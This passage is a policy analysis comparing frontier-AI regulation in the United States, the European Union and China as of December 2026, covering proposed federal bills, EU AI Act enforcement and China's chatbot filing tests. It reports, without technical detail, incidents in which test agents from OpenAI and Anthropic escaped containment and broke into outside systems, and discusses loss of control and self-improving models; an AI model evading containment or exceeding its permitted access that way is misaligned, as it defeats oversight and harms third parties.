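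The order suggests several legal arguments against state laws, and none looks strong against SB 53. One is that a state law conflicts with existing federal rules, but no federal statute on frontier models exists for SB 53 to conflict with. Another is that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who bore the cost were in other states. A claim that SB 53 violates free speech by forcing companies to publish their views on risk may have a better chance.

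The task force has not stopped the frontier laws. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and was still in force in early December 2026. The order did not deter other states either. Governor Hochul signed New York's law eight days after it was issued, and Illinois followed in July.

The White House then asked Congress to do what the order could not, in a framework announced on 20 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes the framework's seven priorities for Congress, which include child protection, free speech, American dominance in AI and the preemption of "cumbersome" state laws. The framework favoured light regulation and had no legal force.

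### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and mostly dealt with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws. Their statements and actions shifted noticeably after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April.

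In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It was the first serious preemption proposal to include federal duties for frontier developers. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by independent verification organizations, private bodies federally licensed to check developers' safety claims. The penalty would be $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

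The draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, license the auditors. CAISI existed only because the commerce secretary had created it, and the draft would have established it by statute. The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

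In return, states would lose some of their power for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that states would keep general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and rules for AI products already in use, such as companion chatbots. But the clause could override the three state laws on frontier developers.

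This was a much better offer than the moratorium because it replaced the state duties with fairly similar federal ones and added audits, which California and New York do not require. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a technology industry trade group, feared that the audits would put trade secrets at risk.

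Obernolte and Trahan separated the frontier part from the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the break-in in support of the bill, saying this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from Trahan's office.

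The new bill would have preempted less state law than the June draft. Policy Gradients, a publication that favours the bill, explains that it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Some safety groups thought it still preempted too much. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

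On 16 September the same group and many others, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that would let states go further. In November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with such a floor.

### The three proposals of December 2026

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with Trahan's revised bill. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

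| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval needed for every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
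| Direct limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes, CAISI may set them |
| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom because it contains no binding federal safety standards. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would have had a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license the auditors, receive incident reports and write the detailed rules. Three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, were due within 180 days. The government could therefore decide what a framework must cover, but it could not set a required level of safety for models. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the commerce secretary could order a model suspended or limited if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up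 to $10 million for violating the order.

The July bill borrowed much of its language from SB 53, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but its definition of a critical safety incident was wider on loss of control. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt, while Trahan's summary of the federal bill lists loss of control without that condition. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore have been more likely to trigger a compulsory report under the federal bill. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the November revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement.

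Hashim and colleagues regard Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing law, as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and written that only legislation could bind every developer, not just the willing ones. The government would need to appoint a regulator and find qualified testers before approvals could begin.

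Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Rep. Sara Jacobs also promised civil penalties and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, stressed that it left room for her state's own safeguards.

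The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI progress. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Together these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

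Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further still and ban superintelligence outright.

### Who should do the testing

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, favors private testers over government ones because he thinks rules written into law cannot keep up with the technology. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, he called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

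The market would have very few customers, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a separate plan for testing models, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that with so few labs, the government could be faster and more independent. If developers choose and pay their testers, as they do in Illinois, a tester that fails one developer's model may lose a fifth of the market.

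The institute's other point counts against the government option. A compulsory test is only as strong as the agency that runs it, and CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year, or about $20 million for each of the five labs if CAISI had spent it on nothing else. Congress would still have had to provide the money, because an authorization only permits later spending.

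### One dangerous model under three laws

Suppose a company has trained a model that can take over the control systems of water utilities and do most of the research needed to build its successor. The company plans to give the model to its own engineers on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. Assume for now that whichever law applies is fully in operation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company follows its published framework, adds some safeguards and has an independent organization check its work. If the framework is weak but meets the minimum requirements, the organization may find nothing wrong. Nobody has to approve the release, so the model comes out on 1 July unless the government steps in. Officials would have to learn about the danger, conclude that it is serious enough for an emergency order, and issue the order in time. The company must presumably discuss self-improvement in its framework,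 but it can let the model continue the research.

Under the MONITOR Act, the company can't release the same model until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company can release the model if the regulator doesn't act in time. But the MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so the company's engineers can still start using the model on 1 June and begin work on its successor.

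The SAFE AI Act would catch the model earliest. Government evaluators would test it before 1 June and find that it fails the standard for cyberattacks, and the commerce secretary would block its release. CAISI could also require humans to keep directing the research. If the evaluators missed the danger and the model later broke into a utility without anyone asking it to, the developer would have to pay for the damage, but only up to what the company owns. It is less clear who would pay if a criminal used the model for the same attack, because the liability rule addresses actions nobody intended.

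However, if the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply until about September 2028. Until then it would work much like the weakest bill, with no embedded evaluators or safety standards, and the government would have little beyond the emergency order.

### A uniform rule or the states first

A national rule would reduce paperwork, but there are better arguments for it. A dangerous model is dangerous in every state, and it is odd for California legislators to decide what people in Ohio may use. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and classified knowledge about weapons, without which it is hard to judge some of the worst risks. It can also negotiate with China, which the states cannot do.

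Those who want states to act first argue mainly that states move faster. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws while Congress was still arguing. In their November article, Hashim and colleagues call the states the best chance for fast and decisive action, and note that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature from January on Newsom's proposals. Congress can also learn from state laws what works. SB 53, for example, showed that a reporting rule tied to injuries would miss the Hugging Face break-in.

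A federal minimum that states can exceed gives both sides part of what they want, but companies would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. It might be fairer to preempt state laws only once equally strict federal rules are in effect. If a federal law suspended state rules for three years from the day it passed, but its own rules took 18 months to start, developers would spend those first 18 months under neither set of rules.

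### Why none of the bills is law

A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full House or Senate votes on it, and the committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides which bills it takes up. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the July version of the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and one other committee, and Energy and Commerce had not finished with it by September. Brett Guthrie, who chairs Energy and Commerce, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", but he did not have to take up this bill.

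Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The majority's leaders control what the House votes on, and Speaker Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. The two newest proposals have not cleared committee, since Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft on which its sponsors want comments.

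A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party has. Reconciliation would not help much, because a licensing system is regulation, not a budget measure. Each party can therefore block the other, and the obvious deal would give Democrats strict federal rules and Republicans preemption of state laws. Senate negotiators were discussing such a deal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws.

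On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the bill the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on still appeared far from a deal.

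The revised FRONTIER Act shows how hard the trade is to make. The July version had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The November version has the floor that safety groups asked for, but Obernolte is no longer a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Either bill would need Republican votes in the Senate even if every Democrat there supported it.

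The president can then veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump's framework asked Congress to preempt state laws, but all three bills leave stricter state laws in place. A veto is not certain, because the MONITOR Act is close to his administration's current practice. But the threat of a veto gives Republicans in Congress another reason to hold out for preemption.

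This Congress also ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. She set out six principles for frontier AI in October. Bills will still face the 60-vote rule and a possible veto.

Congress has passed narrower AI laws. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The harm it addresses had identifiable victims, and few companies were willing to oppose the law in public. It is harder to win support for preventing a catastrophe that has not happened.

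Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. In March 2020 the Senate passed about $2 trillion in relief by 96 votes to 0, two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks people in the AI industry have given up on legislation too early. But even after a fast vote, the SAFE AI Act would take a long time to come into force. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most of it would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that there was perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year.

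## The European Union: binding duties enforced with fines

The European Union's AI Act already provides much of what the sponsors of the three bills in Congress want: binding safety duties for frontier models, a regulator, and a power to take a dangerous model off the market. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in the EU's 27 member states. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but one chapter regulates the models themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. The Commission's powers under this chapter apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

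### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Anyone who puts one on the EU market has modest duties that do little to prevent a catastrophe. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they must document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

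Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market or harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. In practice, whether a model falls in this class depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The machine that would take more than three years to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in about 116 days. The EU has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales has the same duties as Google if its model is in this class.

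A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold. This makes the EU's threshold less rigid than California's, because officials can respond to a model that became dangerous without much computation in training, provided they notice it.

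The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from its online edition of the Act, gives the four extra duties for this class:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
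- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

California's SB 53 punishes a company that breaks its own promises, whereas the AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan can still break the law in the EU. But the Act does not specify how much risk is too much, so a developer has to guess whether the Commission, and later the EU's courts, will think it has done enough.

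### The code of practice

A code of practice is meant to clarify how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers in the systemic-risk class may use the code to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that does not adopt the code must demonstrate its compliance to the Commission by other means.

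The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies even if nobody is injured, so on its face the code would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold for a report.

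Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but refusing to sign the code exposes it to closer scrutiny. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information. Christoph thinks this only works as an incentive if the AI Office visibly treats the two groups differently. Companies also have a financial reason to sign, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

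### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission's enforcement powers escalate in steps, and most cases would presumably end before the last one. The Commission starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. It can fine a company just for refusing or for supplying incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The office must first consult a board of the member states' representatives. Procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow the Commission to demand the source code, the model's weights, and every level of access that the company's own employees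 have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers do. OpenAI did not give METR and Redwood Research comparable access after the break-in.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law.

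The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company with 50 billion euros in turnover could be fined up to 1.5 billion euros, proportionally the same as 1,800 euros for a person who earns 60,000. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for the same company would be one million dollars per violation.

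The 15 million euro figure matters only for companies with less than 500 million euros in turnover. A start-up with 50 million euros in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. A company has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, and it can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

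Enforcement takes time. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros in December 2025. At that speed, an AI case opened in December 2026 would end in December 2028, long after the developer had replaced the model.

The Commission's procedural rules let it keep a model off the market before opening a case if it finds an apparent violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A company might challenge this power in court, because the Act doesn't mention it and the Commission adopted the rules to fill in procedural details.

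MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulators, reports that Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, believes the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Article 93 contradicts the first claim. But Scannell also makes a fair point that a restriction might not matter if people could still find the model online. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models, anyone can keep a copy that a recall cannot retrieve.

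### The first requests and the planned investigations

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. That was less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and days after Anthropic disclosed its own cases.

Foo (2026) reported that the two companies had informed Commission officials before going public. But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Confidential reporting lets a regulator act early, but it prevents everyone else from judging whether the regulator does so.

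The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies around the world received one, according to MLex, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about the four duties of Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Sending them to so many companies at once was a sensible way to begin, because it gives the office a baseline and no company can complain of being singled out.

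OpenAI and Anthropic got further letters about the break-ins. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that escape control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

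On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) adds that officials wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies". Opening a case would not mean either company had broken the law, and the Commission could still close it without a fine.

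### Does the Act cover a test inside a company?

The Act may not apply to the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a separate article excludes those activities from the law's scope, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The agents escaped during tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious defence. The exemption also has a reasonable purpose, because researchers often don't know what a model can do until they test it, and a law that punished them for testing would discourage it.

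The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach the real world, but by accident, which does not fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system, and neither company meant to run one.

A better argument, which the Commission made to MLex, is that using a model inside a company, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as putting it on the market. The Act's preamble, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarizes, gives this some support. If a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model generally counts as being on the market. The preamble exempts purely internal processes, unless the model poses systemic risk. However, a preamble only helps to interpret a law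 and cannot override its articles. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, which is hard to apply to an experiment on an American company's own servers.

The exemption covers a model only until it goes on the market, so its application here may depend on whether the models had already been released. The Next Web identifies OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two that broke out, while MLex describes the models as unreleased. If Europeans could already buy access to Sol at the time of the test, OpenAI would struggle to call it a prototype.

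The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by examining the companies' released models. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that cannot contain its agents in a test may well have misjudged the same danger in the models it sells. The Commission could also punish an evasive answer to its letters, however the courts read the exemption.

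Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. The Commission has promised only to assess incidents case by case, which he considers insufficient for legal certainty. If the exemption turns out to be broad, he said, "the AI Act would need to be updated". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent once it escapes.

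Uuk's reading would make more sensible policy, since the danger to outsiders does not depend on whether the company has started selling the model. But courts have to apply the text, which mostly concerns products. If the companies win, Europe will have much the same gap as California.

### What 36 people can do

The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026. In a reply to the Polish member of parliament Piotr Müller, Virkkunen put the number at over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

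The unit has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies it supervises. That is enough to read reports, ask follow-up questions and notice when a company's answers contradict its own publications, but not to test every model. In an invented example, half the unit works only on evaluations, in three teams of six that each spend two months on a model. They could test 18 models a year, and the other 18 people would have to do everything else, including the legal cases against two companies with far larger budgets. In practice the unit will have to choose a few models to test and rely on the developers' own tests for the rest.

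For outside help, the Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel or hire independent evaluators, but it must consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in the past year. This is a reasonable precaution against capture, but it may also exclude some of the people who know the models best, because the leading testing organizations tend to work with the developers. Christoph says qualified evaluators are even scarcer than the unit's own staff.

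*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU AI Office would add 38 people. These are probably the same posts that Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts at about 40, to be shared in 2027 between the evaluation and compliance units, which would then have about 110 people in total. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned the Commission in May that its staffing did not match the task. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also described difficulties with recruitment, although the office did attract some well-known researchers, such as Jan Brauner from Oxford.

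In the months before August, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access.

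### Lobbying, delay and pressure from Washington

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no special duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament wanted to add them, and companies tried to limit the new duties. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the Act's "high-risk" category. The same month, more than 150 executives from European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

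The strongest resistance came from governments. In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without any penalties. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The episode resembles Stigler's account of industries shaping regulation for their own benefit, except that these firms wanted less regulation and ministers sought it for them.

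Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The duties became binding, but the strict ones applied only above the compute threshold, and a code of practice would supply the details. Two months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of parliament felt misled because they had heard so much about European independence.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the Act. Virkkunen said she opposed a delay but wanted the technical standards and national authorities to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The standards and authorities were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its technology laws, saying that consultations had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice.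 The final version delays the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

The omnibus did not change the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Politics probably explains this at least as well as the missing standards do. High-risk rules fall on banks, manufacturers and employers in every member state, who can complain to their own governments, while the frontier rules fall mainly on American companies.

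The US government has pushed back against European regulation of American technology companies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That September, after the European Commission fined Google almost three billion euros in a competition case, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

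All of this happened before any fine under the AI Act, but it affects the consequences a fine would have for the EU. The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so when it decides whether to fine OpenAI 3% of its turnover, it has to consider German carmakers that fear tariffs. It would be tempted to accept a binding promise from the company instead, with no fine and no formal finding of guilt. But Washington would find it awkward to defend OpenAI's conduct in this case, because California's attorney general is already suing the company over safety.

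### The burden on European firms

The executives who signed the letters had a serious argument, because Europe has few frontier developers and Mistral has to satisfy the same four duties as Google with a fraction of the revenue and fewer lawyers. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, also criticized the complexity of the EU's technology rules, including the AI Act, in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. Firms that only use AI can also suffer if developers keep their newest models out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulators.

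Defenders of the Act reply that its strict duties mostly bind foreign companies. The Next Web describes Europe as "refereeing a contest it is not competing in". European companies are mainly customers, and they benefit if the models they build on are well documented and less likely to fail. An American developer that sells in Europe has to meet the same rules as Mistral, so the Act gives it no advantage there. Europe was also behind long before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Lagodinsky blames a lack of capital to finance European alternatives, and weakening the law would not provide that capital.

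The reply works well for the frontier rules but less well for the rest of the Act, where the costs fall on thousands of ordinary European businesses. Even Meta's decision in 2024 had more to do with the EU's privacy law than with the AI Act. However, the threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. When negotiators chose it in 2023, hardly any models were above it, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The Commission can raise the threshold. Unless it does, the strict duties will gradually apply to models that are nowhere near the frontier, including some from the small European firms that the threshold was meant to spare.

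## China: government filing before public release

China reviews AI services before the public can use them, which is roughly what the MONITOR Act proposes for the United States. In the EU, developers can launch a model without approval, although the EU can take a dangerous model off the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, runs China's reviews under interim measures that took effect in August 2023.

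The filing requirement covers generative AI services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. That includes almost any chatbot open to the public. China bases the requirement on whether a service can influence people, whereas California and the EU decide which models to regulate mainly by the computation used in training. A small public chatbot therefore has to file in China, even though a much more capable model used only inside a company does not.

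Officials call the procedure a filing, which under Chinese law is a lighter duty than a licence because the company only has to inform the authorities. In practice, however, companies can fail the process. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that a Hangzhou AI company did not pass at first, was unsure why, and took months to pass.

### From the company's own tests to the public list

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained a model and wants to offer it as a chatbot. It first carries out its own assessment of the service. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the national standard for this assessment, in force since November 2025. A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes the standard as "recommended", but one of the standard's purposes is to support filing, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore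 it.

The start-up writes at least 2,000 questions that might provoke harmful answers, 500 that the chatbot must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. It then tests samples:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Answers to the provocative questions, read by people | 1,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
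| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The chatbot can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 answers are bad. Software also checks at least 1,000 answers, with the same pass mark.

The start-up then applies to the CAC's Beijing office. It must also file its algorithm with CAC headquarters, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. According to the Financial Times, local officials ask the models batches of their own questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The provincial office passes successful applications to headquarters for a second review. The whole process takes two months on average in Beijing, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

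If the chatbot passes, the CAC adds it to a public list, which includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). The start-up must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them. It must also update its blocked keywords every week and its test questions every month, and assess the service again after an important update. A travel company that builds an assistant on the filed model only has to register with the local office.

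By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

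### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight count as violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copying, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive uses such as medicine.

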